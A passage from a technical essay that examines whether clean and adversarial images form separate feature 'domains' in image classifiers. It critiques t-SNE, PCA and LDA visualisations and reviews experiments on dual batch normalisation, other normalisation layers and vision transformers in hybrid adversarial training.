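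A better test builds the size of the difference into the hypothesis. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) develops a closeness test, whose null hypothesis is that the distance between two distributions is no greater than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10, the test shouldn't reject the null hypothesis for a distance of 0.06 more often than the false-alarm rate allows, even with a million images. It uses a form of MMD that accounts for how spread out the distributions are, which makes values from different pairs of datasets easier to compare.

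The tolerance could be the distance that a harmless change, such as random noise of the same size, produces in the same network. A rejection would then mean that the attack shifts the features more than noise does, which is much closer to what people usually mean by two domains. *USAD* suggests extending its statistics in this way but leaves the formal test to future work.

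## Draw the features without creating a gap

A layer's features can have thousands of dimensions and a plot has only two, so any picture leaves out most of the information. What remains depends on the projection, its settings and what each dot represents. A poor choice can make clean and adversarial examples look far apart when they are close, or well mixed when they differ.

### How t-SNE places the points

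Many published pictures use t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbours together:

1. For each image i, convert the distances d to all other images into affinities that add up to 1:

   p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

2. Choose the width σᵢ so that the image has the desired effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity. An image that divides its affinity equally among 50 others has a perplexity of 50. Common settings are 30 and 50.
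3. Average p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divide by the number of images n. This gives one affinity pᵢⱼ for each pair.
4. Place a point for each image on a two-dimensional map and compute affinities qᵢⱼ there, in proportion to 1/(1 + distance²).
5. Move the points in small steps to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

In effect, all points repel each other and neighbours also attract. The sum in step 5 rises sharply when neighbours end up far apart, but much less when distant images end up close together. Since σᵢ also adapts to how crowded each region is, the sizes of the clusters on the map and the distances between them mean little.

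### Different data, the same picture

Suppose the squared distance between two images is 1 if they are of the same kind (both clean or both adversarial) and 4 if they are not. With σ² = 0.5, the terms in the affinity formula are e⁻¹ for the same kind and e⁻⁴ for different kinds, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Now add 100 to every squared distance. The terms become e⁻¹⁰¹ and e⁻¹⁰⁴, and their ratio is the same. Since affinities are shares of a total, the affinities and the plot don't change.

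The data have changed a lot, though. The silhouette score of an image measures how well its group stands apart:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the image's average distance to the others in its own group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are far apart for their size, and a score of 0 means they aren't separated. In the example, a is 1 and b is 2 at first, which gives a score of 0.5. After the addition they are 10.05 and 10.20, and the score is about 0.015.

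Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) used this property to prove several theorems in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They showed that for any dataset divided into groups, and any number ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with exactly the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity but an average silhouette score ε times as high (Theorem 3). t-SNE can produce different arrangements on different runs, and the theorem covers all of them. They also showed that, for two groups of equal size, a single plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from datasets with any score between 0 and 1 (Corollary 4).

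Theorem 5 shows the opposite problem, that nearly identical data can produce different plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from a given number of points, there are two datasets whose squared distances agree as closely as one likes, one of which can produce the first plot and the other the second. Bergam and his co-authors demonstrated this with 200 points that were all equally far apart. Different changes of at most 1% to the squared distances produced plots that looked completely different.

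They also built an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 single cells. Its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's, although the clusters in its data were much less distinct. The order of the distances was the same in both datasets, so every cell kept its nearest neighbours.

These theorems prove that misleading datasets exist, but they don't show that any particular network's features are among them. High-dimensional data does commonly have a similar property, though. If many features vary independently from image to image, together they add close to a constant to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two normal distributions in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the distances between points became more alike, but the plot hardly changed.

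Ignoring such a constant can also be useful because it removes noise that would otherwise hide real groups. Two groups can be separable even when their silhouette score is low. In the earlier example with a shift of 0.06 in each of 4,096 independent channels, a classifier can be right 97% of the time, but the silhouette score is only about 0.001. Two well-separated clusters in a t-SNE plot may therefore be real groups, but the plot can't show how far apart they are compared with their spread.

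UMAP, the main alternative to t-SNE, has much the same problem. It also combines attraction between neighbours with general repulsion. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes clusters more compact and pronounced. When Bergam and colleagues added a constant, UMAP's clusters moved, but the cells and their impostor still gave similar pictures. UMAP was also very unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points. *EmbedOR* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that UMAP drew handwritten 1s far from 4s and 7s, although some of these digits are easy to confuse. A UMAP plot that agrees with a t-SNE plot therefore only weakly confirms a gap.

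### Real clusters and hidden ones

t-SNE became popular because it often finds groups that exist, and there are proofs that it does so under certain conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed the first phase of the algorithm, in which the software multiplies all pᵢⱼ by a constant, such as 12, to pull neighbours into tight clumps. They showed that each cluster in the data shrinks rapidly to a small ball on the map. How small the ball becomes depends on how much affinity the cluster's members have for images in other clusters.

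Their bound is useful only if each image's affinities to other clusters add up to at most a small constant divided by n. All of an image's affinities add up to about 1/n, so nearly all of its affinity has to be to images in its own cluster. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) gives guarantees that cover, for example, mixtures of well-separated normal distributions.

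These results are consistent with those of Bergam and colleagues, because Linderman and Steinerberger define clusters by affinities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every squared distance. A clear split between clean and adversarial examples in a map may therefore mean that each kind mostly has neighbours of its own kind, even if the two kinds aren't far apart. This is easy to check without a map, by counting how many of each image's 50 nearest neighbours in the original space are of its own kind. If there are equal numbers of both kinds and no difference between them, the average share should be close to 50%.

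The check is worthwhile because t-SNE can also split groups that overlap. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, sampled 500 points from two overlapping normal distributions. The data already had only two dimensions, but t-SNE still drew two well-separated clusters. To find out why, they kept the map fixed, added one point, and moved it in a straight line between the centres of the two distributions. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its best position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. An image that lies between two groups can therefore look like a clear member of one of them. In another test, t-SNE split a smooth, rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points into two pieces.

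t-SNE can hide differences too. Liu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and plotted its features for CIFAR-10 test images together with photographs of textures from another dataset. Most people would call these two domains. But some of the textures landed inside the compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles, and a reader without the labels would have taken them for ordinary members of those classes.

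Small groups of unusual points are especially easy to lose in a plot. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA, a simpler method, kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. A few adversarial examples among thousands of clean ones could disappear in the same way, so a plot should contain similar numbers of both.

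Adding even one point can also ruin a plot. In another of their experiments, 400 points from two normal distributions in 2,000 dimensions formed two clear clusters. Adding a point at the overall mean destroyed the clusters, because it became the nearest neighbour of most other points. To mark the average of the features, it is therefore safer to compute it from the finished map than to add it to the data.

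### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A plot usually shows the first two. This is an orthogonal projection, so two points are never further apart in the plot than in the data. If clean and adversarial examples form separate groups in a PCA plot, they are also separate in the original space.

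Overlap is much weaker evidence, because the two groups may differ in a direction the plot leaves out. Suppose the first two components have standard deviations of 10 and 5, and an attack moves every image by 0.5 in an omitted direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses this direction is right more than 99% of the time, but the plot shows complete overlap.

Something similar happens with real images. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) computed the principal components of CIFAR-10 images from their pixels and projected 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images from a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 onto individual components. The two distributions were indistinguishable on the three leading components but clearly different on three of the components with the least variance. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) had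 already used the larger variance of adversarial images on low-ranked components to detect them.

Cheng and his co-authors explain this with a simple bound. If λ is the variance of clean images along a component and Δ is the perturbation, which they assume to be independent of the image, an attack can multiply the variance by at most

1 + ‖Δ‖² / λ

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes. For a one-step attack at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, ‖Δ‖² is about 3. Along a component with variance 50, the attack can therefore increase the variance by at most 6%. Along one with variance 0.01, it can increase it about 300 times. In their experiments, the one-step attack also came closer to this limit on the last component than Gaussian or uniform noise did.

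These results concern pixels, and a network may amplify or suppress the components that an attack changes, but the same check works for features. We can fit PCA to the features of clean images, project clean and adversarial features onto every component, and plot the difference between their means on each component, divided by the clean standard deviation. The undivided difference should be plotted next to it, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation can make even a trivial shift look enormous.

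Researchers often run PCA first and give t-SNE only the leading components. This can remove a real difference before t-SNE starts, and t-SNE can still exaggerate clusters afterward. Bergam and colleagues found that PCA breaks t-SNE's exact invariance to an added constant, but that datasets with very different silhouette scores could still produce similar plots.

### Projections fitted to the labels

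Some methods, such as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), use the labels "clean" and "adversarial" to choose the projection. LDA uses the direction in which the group means are furthest apart relative to the spread within the groups. This can reveal a difference that PCA misses, but it can also make the groups look separate when their features don't differ.

Suppose we have 200 images with 512 features each, and we want a weighted sum of the features that equals 0 for every clean image and 1 for every adversarial one. This gives 200 equations with 512 unknown weights, which normally have a solution whatever the labels are. LDA can therefore separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels were assigned at random.

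Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, showed this with PLS-DA, a related method popular in biology and chemistry. They generated random points and labelled them at random. As they reduced the ratio of points to features from 2:1 to 1:200, the two groups looked more and more separate. But when they tested the method on points it hadn't been fitted to, the error rates were between 48% and 53%, no better than guessing.

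Having more points than features reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 2,000 images, 512 normally distributed features and random labels, LDA will typically draw the two groups about 1.2 standard deviations apart. That separation implies 72% accuracy on the same images, but accuracy on new images would be 50%.

The remedy is to fit the projection on half of the photographs and draw only the other half. Both versions of a photograph should go into the same half, so that neither version of a plotted photograph is used in the fit. It also helps to swap the labels "clean" and "adversarial" in a random half of the pairs, repeat the whole procedure, and show the result next to the original plot. If the gap is real, it should appear only in the plot with the correct labels.

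### What a dot stands for

Groups look much more distinct when each dot in a plot represents a batch of images rather than a single image. A well-known example is in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016), which proposed adapting a network to a new domain by replacing its BN statistics. The paper compared photographs from Caltech-256 with images of the same classes from the Bing search engine. For each batch of 64 images, it combined the mean and variance of every neuron in a layer into one vector. In t-SNE plots of these vectors, the two sources form separate clusters in both a shallow and a deep layer. A linear classifier could also tell almost perfectly which source a batch came from.

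Averaging 64 independent images from the same group reduces the random variation by a factor of √64 = 8 but leaves the difference between the group means unchanged. Suppose a single number is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, and the best rule that uses it to classify one image as clean or adversarial is right 60% of the time. The best rule for the average of 64 images is then right 98% of the time.

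| Accuracy for one image | Average of 64 images | Average of 256 images |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 66% |
| 55% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A plot of batches can show two tight, distant clusters even when the individual images overlap almost completely, so it is poor evidence that individual images come from two domains. A batch may well be the right unit for a question about batch normalisation, since the layer computes its statistics from batches.

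The almost perfect classifier also calls for some caution. Li and colleagues don't mention held-out batches when they describe this experiment. Caltech-256 has 30,607 images, enough for only 478 separate batches of 64, and the vector for one layer can easily have more than 478 entries.

The plot of 20 channels that started the dispute over clean and adversarial examples shows only running averages over many batches, so readers can't compare the gap with the variation between images.

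A plot of batches should include the batch size and a second set of clean batches from other photographs. A plot of single images next to it would show how much of the separation comes from averaging.

### Separation or a change of class?

A successful attack changes the predicted class, which further complicates plots of clean and adversarial examples. In the last layers of a classifier, images of different classes lie far apart even without an attack.

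Valentim and colleagues used t-SNE maps to score each layer of two CIFAR-10 networks, a 28-layer Wide ResNet and a smaller network called DENSER, which an evolutionary algorithm designed. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. For each layer, they mapped the clean images and their attacked versions with a perplexity of 50. The score is the share of pairs that overlap, meaning that the attacked image is closer to its original on the map than any clean image of another class is.

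The attack was one of the improved versions of PGD from AutoAttack, with 100 steps and ε = 8/255. The networks classified 94.8% and 93.7% of clean images correctly, and the attack reduced both accuracies to nearly zero. The overlap score was close to 1 in the first layers of both networks and close to 0 at the end. In the Wide ResNet, it was almost zero in every layer after the first block of the last group.

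The early scores don't rule out a systematic shift. In the example with 4,096 independent channels, the attack moves an image by only about 4% of the distance between unrelated images, so each attacked image is by far the closest neighbour of its own original, and t-SNE will usually draw them together. The score would be close to 1, even though a classifier could tell clean images from attacked ones. Using different photographs for the clean and attacked images wouldn't make the shift much more visible. With 1,000 of each, only about 55% of an image's 50 nearest neighbours would be of its own kind.

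The late scores have the opposite weakness. On the map of DENSER's last layer, clean images form one cluster per class. If an attack moves a cat image into the dog cluster, the attacked image will almost always be further from its original than the nearest dog is, so the pair no longer overlaps. Because the attack succeeded on nearly every image, we would expect a score near 0 even if the attacked images were indistinguishable from ordinary members of their new classes.

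These maps make it hard to tell how much of the late separation comes from the change of class. In the last layer of the Wide ResNet, the attacked images were more scattered than the clean ones and formed clusters of mixed true classes, which might mean they didn't simply join the clean clusters. But t-SNE distorts density, so the scatter may not mean much.

There are two direct ways to test whether the attack has done more than change the predicted class. One is to check whether attacked images that the network labels "dog" still separate from clean images with the same predicted label. The other is to calculate the score separately for failed attacks, which leave the predicted class unchanged. The second test needs a weaker attack or a robust network. Cianfarani and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network, for example, still classified 44.2% of attacked images correctly.

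The exact layer at which the score falls is also uncertain. In DENSER, the score dropped at an early convolution, returned to nearly 1 a few layers later, and then fell to 0. The later layers may have temporarily suppressed the perturbation, or the map of the early layer may have been misleading. Measuring distance in the original feature space would help decide between these explanations. Valentim and her co-authors also report that they couldn't reproduce the pre-trained Wide ResNet's results when they tried to retrain the models, so the pattern may depend on details of training.

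A t-SNE plot by Gao and colleagues has the same ambiguity. It shows features from near the end of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, with one colour per CIFAR-10 class. They conclude from it that adversarial images have lost the semantic information in clean images, and that the two kinds are quite different. But when adversarial images of cats move to the region for dogs, the colours mix even if the overall distribution stays the same. Colouring the same points by predicted class might well restore clusters of a single colour.

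Their comparison of MMD values is better evidence of a difference because it uses the original features. Among five layers of the ResNet-18, the last hidden layer had the largest value. But MMD depends on the kernel width, so values from different layers are only roughly comparable.

In a study of pedestrian detectors in *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used t-SNE to plot features from 525 clean and 525 adversarial photographs. They took the features from just before the detector's final stage and reduced them with PCA before running t-SNE. The clean and adversarial points occupied displaced but partly overlapping regions, and in some places they nearly coincided. Huang and colleagues infer that the features shift in a consistent direction instead of scattering at random.

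The plot can't establish this, since directions on a t-SNE map don't correspond to directions in the original space. The clean and adversarial images are also separate photographs, so differences in scene or lighting could contribute to the displacement. t-SNE plots readily show such differences. In *Revised Conditional t-SNE* (Heiter et al., 2023), a plot of cells from several sources shows two batches processed with a different laboratory technology lying apart from all the others.

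With clean and adversarial versions of the same photographs, one can measure directly whether the shift has a consistent direction. Subtract the clean features from the adversarial ones for each photograph, which gives a shift vector v, and compute

‖average of v‖² / average of ‖v‖²

The result is 1 if all images move by the same vector and about 1/n if n images move in unrelated directions.

### A checklist for the plot

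1. Put all groups into one run of the projection. Separate runs produce maps whose positions have nothing to do with each other.

2. Use the same photographs for both kinds and join each clean image to its adversarial version by a line. If there are too many lines to read, a random hundred will do. Lines that lead from one class cluster to another indicate a change of class. In a PCA plot, short parallel lines suggest a common shift, but in a t-SNE plot their directions mean nothing.

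3. Add the same photographs with random noise of the same size as the attack. Noise shifted the BN statistics about as much as an attack in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so a gap between clean and adversarial images may not be specific to attacks. A second group of clean photographs shows what the method does when there is no difference to find.

4. Colour the points once by true class and once by predicted class, and mark the images on which the attack failed.

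5. Vary the settings. For t-SNE, try several perplexities, such as 10, 30 and 100, and several random starts. Linderman and Steinerberger found that a random start can tangle even a simple line. Liu and colleagues warn that a low perplexity breaks the data into spurious small clusters, while a very high one can merge real clusters. The perplexity should also be well above the number of versions of each photograph, or the map will mostly show which versions belong together. Show the maps that disagree as well as the clearest one.

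6. If the projection uses the labels, draw only held-out photographs and add a plot with shuffled labels.

7. State in the caption what a dot represents, how many images went into it, and which layer and network the features came from. For PCA, give the share of the variance that the two axes cover.

8. Report a distance between the two groups in the original feature space, together with the distances for noise and for a second clean set. If the plot shows a wide gap and these distances are nearly equal, look for the difference in individual directions or by class before relying on the plot.

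## Check whether the gap affects training and robustness

Even a clear gap between clean and adversarial features may be harmless. The two-domain hypothesis became influential because it explained why hybrid training failed. According to the hypothesis, BN layers can't estimate good statistics from a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, so the network loses its robustness. Testing this explanation requires changing one component at a time. Dual BN changes both the normalisation statistics and the affine parameters, so a full test needs four networks: one that shares both, one that separates both, and two that each separate only one.

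### One component at a time

Rebuffi and colleagues compared three of these networks, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Accuracy under attack fell almost to zero by the end of training with one shared set of BN layers, but stayed above 34% with dual BN. The third network, which shared μ and σ but had separate γ and β for each kind of image, matched dual BN.

This suggests that separate statistics are unnecessary, but according to the appendix, the third network's adversarial branch always used the accumulated running statistics, even during training, so the adversarial images were never standardised with the statistics of a mixed batch. Running statistics may also improve robustness on their own. When Xie and Yuille switched to them for the last ten epochs, accuracy against PGD-2000 rose by 3.0 points in a network trained only on adversarial images and by 1.6 points in one with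 dual BN.

Zhang and colleagues trained all four networks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 architecture. If a network has two sets of statistics or parameters, the table gives the result for the adversarial set.

| Accuracy, % (Zhang and colleagues) | Clean, 8/255 | PGD-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD-10, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of BN layers | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 | 93.70 | 29.86 | 0.48 |
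| Separate statistics only | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 | 55.91 | 21.92 | 10.64 |
| Separate affine parameters only | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 | 60.02 | 30.89 | 23.43 |
| Dual BN | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 | 61.84 | 31.67 | 23.14 |

Separate affine parameters give nearly the full benefit of dual BN at both budgets, while separate statistics give about nine tenths of it at 8/255 but less than half at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training being much harder at 16/255. If mixed statistics were the main obstacle, separating them should help more at the larger budget, where the gap is presumably wider.

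The results depend heavily on the attack. Under PGD-10 at 8/255, all four networks score between 49% and 52%, which taken alone would suggest that neither component matters. Under PGD-10 at 16/255, the network with one set of BN layers even scores higher than the one with separate statistics, but the order reverses under AutoAttack. Hybrid training with ordinary BN also fails on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which undermines the exception Xie and Yuille described for small datasets and small budgets.

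Short PGD attacks are still in use. *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) keeps dual BN because of a "distribution mismatch" between clean and adversarial images, and measures robustness with seven-step PGD.

Small differences in these results mean little. Other tables in the paper by Zhang and colleagues give 22.51% instead of 23.14% for dual BN at 16/255. Many of the AutoAttack figures in those tables are multiples of 0.1%, which may mean those runs used only 1,000 test images. The standard error would then be about 1.3 points, not counting variation between training runs.

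### What separate affine parameters can correct

The success of separate affine parameters does not show that mixed statistics are harmless, because γ and β can undo a shift. Take again a channel with mean 0 on clean images, mean 2 on adversarial images and standard deviation 1 on both. A half-and-half batch has μ = 1 and σ = 1.41. If the adversarial branch learns γ = 1.41 and β = −1, its output is

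1.41 × (x − 1)/1.41 − 1 = x − 2

which is what adversarial statistics alone would have given. With γ = 1.41 and β = 1, the clean branch gets x, which is also correct. The reverse doesn't work. Separate statistics bring both kinds to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but one shared γ can't then make a channel count for clean images and switch it off for adversarial ones.

So separate affine parameters can do almost everything that separate statistics can, and more. Their success is compatible with both explanations.

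Training with the wrong statistics is a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues first trained a network only on adversarial images but standardised them with the statistics of clean images. The clean images were used only to compute μ and σ, not to update the weights. Accuracy under PGD-10 was about the same as when the adversarial images were standardised with their own statistics. They then swapped the statistics in hybrid training with dual BN at 16/255, so that clean images used adversarial statistics and vice versa. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.40% with the swap and 22.51% without it.

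In the example channel, mixed statistics put the adversarial images 0.71 standard deviations from zero, and clean statistics put them 2 away. The swap therefore creates a larger error than mixing does, yet it did no visible damage, presumably because the branch's own γ and β learned to compensate. Mixed statistics may still do harm when a single γ and β must work for both clean and adversarial images.

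Affine parameters can also differ widely even when the statistics are close. *DAT* (2024) trains a ResNet-18 with one set of BN layers for ordinary images and their adversarial versions, and another for images with altered frequencies and their adversarial versions. It reports that, by cosine similarity, the means and variances of the two sets were close but γ and β were far apart. Cosine similarity makes the variances look slightly more alike than they are, because vectors of positive numbers always point in broadly similar directions.

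### Statistics have to match the parameters

After training, you can freeze a network and swap only its stored statistics, as Zhang and colleagues did in the adversarial branch of their dual BN networks.

| Statistics used in the adversarial branch | PGD-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | PGD-10, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, from adversarial images | 51.33% | 46.19% | 31.67% | 22.51% |
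| Recalibrated, from clean images | 51.75% | 46.55% | 32.73% | 24.40% |
| Taken from the clean branch | 17.1% | 9.16% | 10.02% | 9.80% |

The last two rows both use statistics of clean images, but those statistics were collected with different affine parameters in the network. At 8/255, this difference lowers accuracy under PGD-10 by 35 points. In the clean branch, robustness stayed at or near zero with every set of statistics. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the affine parameters determine robustness at test time.

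But their own results contain a counterexample. The network with separate statistics but only one γ and β per channel has the same weights for both kinds of image, so any difference between its two sets of statistics comes from the images. At 8/255, the choice of statistics hardly affects accuracy under AutoAttack, which is 42.96% with the adversarial statistics and 42.95% with the clean ones. The clean statistics also give 89.22% accuracy on clean images, arguably the best compromise in the experiment. At 16/255, switching from adversarial to clean statistics raises clean accuracy from 55.91% to 86.35% but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack from 10.64% to 0%.

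In that network, the gap in μ and σ is large enough to change the network's behaviour completely. Possibly the network had to treat the two kinds of image differently during training, and only the statistics could differ between them. If so, the training setup partly determines the size of the gap, and a small gap in a dual BN network is weak evidence about a network with shared parameters.

Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, studied mixed statistics in the object detector RetinaNet. Its final layers process five feature maps that have different resolutions and differently distributed values. They varied whether the five maps shared statistics during training and whether they shared the stored statistics used afterwards. They scored the detector by average precision, where higher is better.

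| Statistics during training | Stored statistics | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 39.1 |
| Separate | Separate | 39.1 |
| Separate | Shared | 34.1 |
| Shared | Separate | 2.1 |

Mixing the five feature maps did no harm as long as the detector treated them the same way in training and in use. Separate affine parameters raised the best score by only 0.1, whereas they matter a lot in hybrid adversarial training. All five maps are used for the same task, finding objects, which may be why one γ and β are enough.

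This finding complicates what should be the ideal positive control. Tareen and Yuan trained a ResNet-18 on five different datasets, each with its own final layer. With one set of BN layers it reached 91.5% on handwritten digits and 47.3% on Tiny ImageNet, and with five sets it reached 99.6% and 66.2%. But their training procedure sends each dataset through the network in its own batch. If they kept that procedure for the shared BN layers, the network trained on separate statistics and then used shared ones, as Wu and Johnson's detector did when it lost 5 points. The lower scores with one set could come from this inconsistency instead of from the differences between the datasets.

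The same mistake is easy to make in hybrid adversarial training. A fair test of shared BN layers requires every batch to mix clean and adversarial images in the same proportions.

### Evidence that statistics matter at test time

The main contrary evidence comes from Awais and colleagues, who took networks trained only on clean images and replaced the stored statistics with those of the attacked batch. On MNIST at ε = 0.2 (51/255), accuracy rose from 7.7% to 69.3% under an attack that amounts to PGD without the random start. Under PGD, it rose from 23.1% to 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.4% to 19.0% on ImageNet. They inferred that outdated statistics cause much of the vulnerability to attack.

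The paper doesn't state whether the attack was recomputed after the statistics were changed. This matters because a network with different μ and σ is a different function, and a perturbation tuned to the old one may not fool the new one. The paper describes taking the new statistics from an already perturbed batch, which suggests that the attack came first. A fair test would compute the attack with the layers in the same mode that the network uses to classify.

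Zhang and colleagues did a similar experiment in the other order. They computed statistics from adversarial images in the clean branch, froze them, and then measured 0% robustness under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack at 8/255. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the perturbation budget, which was about 5/255 for CIFAR-10 in the earlier one. Benz and colleagues also saw robustness fall when they adapted the statistics to adversarial examples.

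Awais and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks that store no statistics. PGD still reduced accuracy to 30.1% with layer normalisation and 29.0% with no normalisation, compared with 23.8% with BN. The networks without stored statistics lost 50 points or more, and outdated statistics can't explain that loss.

The reported benefit of using the attacked batch's statistics also shrinks after adversarial training, from 102% to 31% under PGD on CIFAR-10. These are relative gains, so the same gain in percentage points becomes a smaller percentage when the starting accuracy is higher. For example, a gain of 23.5 points is 102% of a starting accuracy of 23.1%, but 47% of a starting accuracy of 50%.

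*Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) also reports a large effect. It changes how BN estimates its statistics by pulling many noisy estimates towards a common value. With a ResNet-9 and batches of 64, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03 rose from 0.19% to 32.05%. At ten times that ε, accuracy was still 8.44%, which can be a sign that the attack is failing. PGD can overstate robustness by more than 40 points, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment above, so this result needs to be checked with AutoAttack before it can be treated as strong evidence.

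### Normalisation without a batch

Layer, instance and group normalisation compute statistics for each image separately. Layer normalisation computes a mean and standard deviation over all the image's channels, instance normalisation over each channel, and group normalisation over groups of channels. If mixed statistics were the problem, replacing BN with any of these should solve it.

Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 with group normalisation on clean and adversarial images at 16/255. It had 39.0% accuracy against PGD-2000, almost the same as the network trained on adversarial images alone. This was good evidence for their explanation, because the network had only one set of affine parameters (γ and β). But Rebuffi and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost almost all its robustness with shared group or layer normalisation, and recovered it when clean and adversarial images had separate γ and β.

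Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the conflict to the attack, which was untargeted in their experiments and targeted in Xie and Yuille's. Their explanation is plausible because a network can withstand a targeted attack and fail under an untargeted one, but the experiments also differ in depth, budget and the number of attack steps in training. Running an untargeted attack on a network trained the way Xie and Yuille trained theirs would show whether the type of attack explains the conflict.

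The CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues at 16/255 fall in between.

| Normalisation in the ResNet | AutoAttack accuracy, one γ and β | AutoAttack accuracy, separate γ and β |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.48% | 22.51% (dual BN) |
| Instance | 1.20% | 16.10% |
| Layer | 11.80% | 16.90% |
| Group | 14.50% | 18.30% |

Group and layer normalisation keep a good part of the robustness with one γ and β, so avoiding the batch may help. But instance normalisation avoids it too and fails almost as badly as BN. Some other property of these layers must therefore matter as well. (The table also covers a vision transformer, where the labels of the clean and adversarial branches appear to be swapped.)

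Removing normalisation altogether has had mixed success. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed it to solve the problem of mixed statistics, but Rebuffi and colleagues report that it weakens robustness against stronger attacks. The 2022 paper also illustrated the mixture problem by comparing BN statistics from two separate networks, one trained normally and the other adversarially. All their weights differ, so the comparison is even less informative than the 2019 plot.

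Vision transformers extend the test because they use layer normalisation by default. Rebuffi and colleagues trained one with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. For networks with separate parts for clean and adversarial images, the table gives clean accuracy using the clean parts and accuracy under a 40-step attack using the adversarial parts.

| Training of the transformer | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
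|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0 | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | 0 | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Both, everything shared | 0 | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both, separate γ and β in every layer | 38,000 | 83.63% | 50.02% |
| Both, separate classification tokens | 768 | 83.56% | 49.87% |

Hybrid training fails completely in this transformer, although no layer mixes statistics. Adding a second version of the CLS token, which takes only 768 parameters, repairs most of the damage. The final classifier averages only the other tokens, so the CLS token affects the result only through the information it passes to them.

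Robustness is still about 6 points below that of purely adversarial training. Lowering the weight of the clean images in the loss from 0.5 to 0.4 raised robustness to 52.19%. Rebuffi and colleagues leave open why such a small addition has such a large effect.

### When the training attack stops working

Hybrid training may also fail because the attack used in training is too weak. Zhang and colleagues trained with a ten-step PGD attack. At 16/255, the network with one set of BN layers kept 29.86% accuracy against PGD-10 but only 0.48% against AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

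Xie and Yuille's appendix supports this explanation. They varied the number of attack steps in training and always tested against PGD-2000.

| Attack steps in training | Both kinds, one set of BN layers | Both kinds, dual BN | Adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 32.8% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 34.1% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 20.9% | 38.3% | 39.2% |

The network with one set of BN layers depends heavily on a strong training attack, much more than the others do. Nothing in the table suggests that this network had stopped improving at 30 steps. Rebuffi and colleagues trained with only two steps, so the collapse of their shared networks is less surprising. In their fully shared transformer, some of the filters that process the pixels had degenerated in the same way as in networks trained with a one-step attack. They describe all these cases as catastrophic overfitting,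 in which robustness to real attacks disappears during training.

Training on clean images could encourage this. Both terms of the hybrid loss can fall if the network classifies clean images by whatever works best and its gradients make a short attack get stuck. This solution has less of an advantage when clean and adversarial images have separate parameters. This is only a conjecture, but it would explain why the ranking of the four networks depends so much on the attack. The explanation doesn't require any particular distance between clean and adversarial features.

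### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the two-domain hypothesis with a two-task hypothesis. Hybrid training uses the same weights to classify clean images as accurately as possible and to withstand attacks, and these goals conflict. Any component used for only one task can ease the conflict, whether or not it involves normalisation.

They tested this at 16/255 with two networks, each with a single set of BN layers. In one, clean and adversarial images had separate linear layers at the end and shared everything before them. In the other, both kinds of image shared the whole network, and the loss also included the KL divergence between the network's predictions for a clean image and for its adversarial version.

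| Network (Zhang and colleagues, 16/255) | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of BN layers | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
| Separate final layers, adversarial | 60.72% | 28.84% | 16.50% |
| Separate final layers, clean | 91.43% | 2.21% | 1.30% |
| Output-matching loss | 68.86% | 33.61% | 23.60% |
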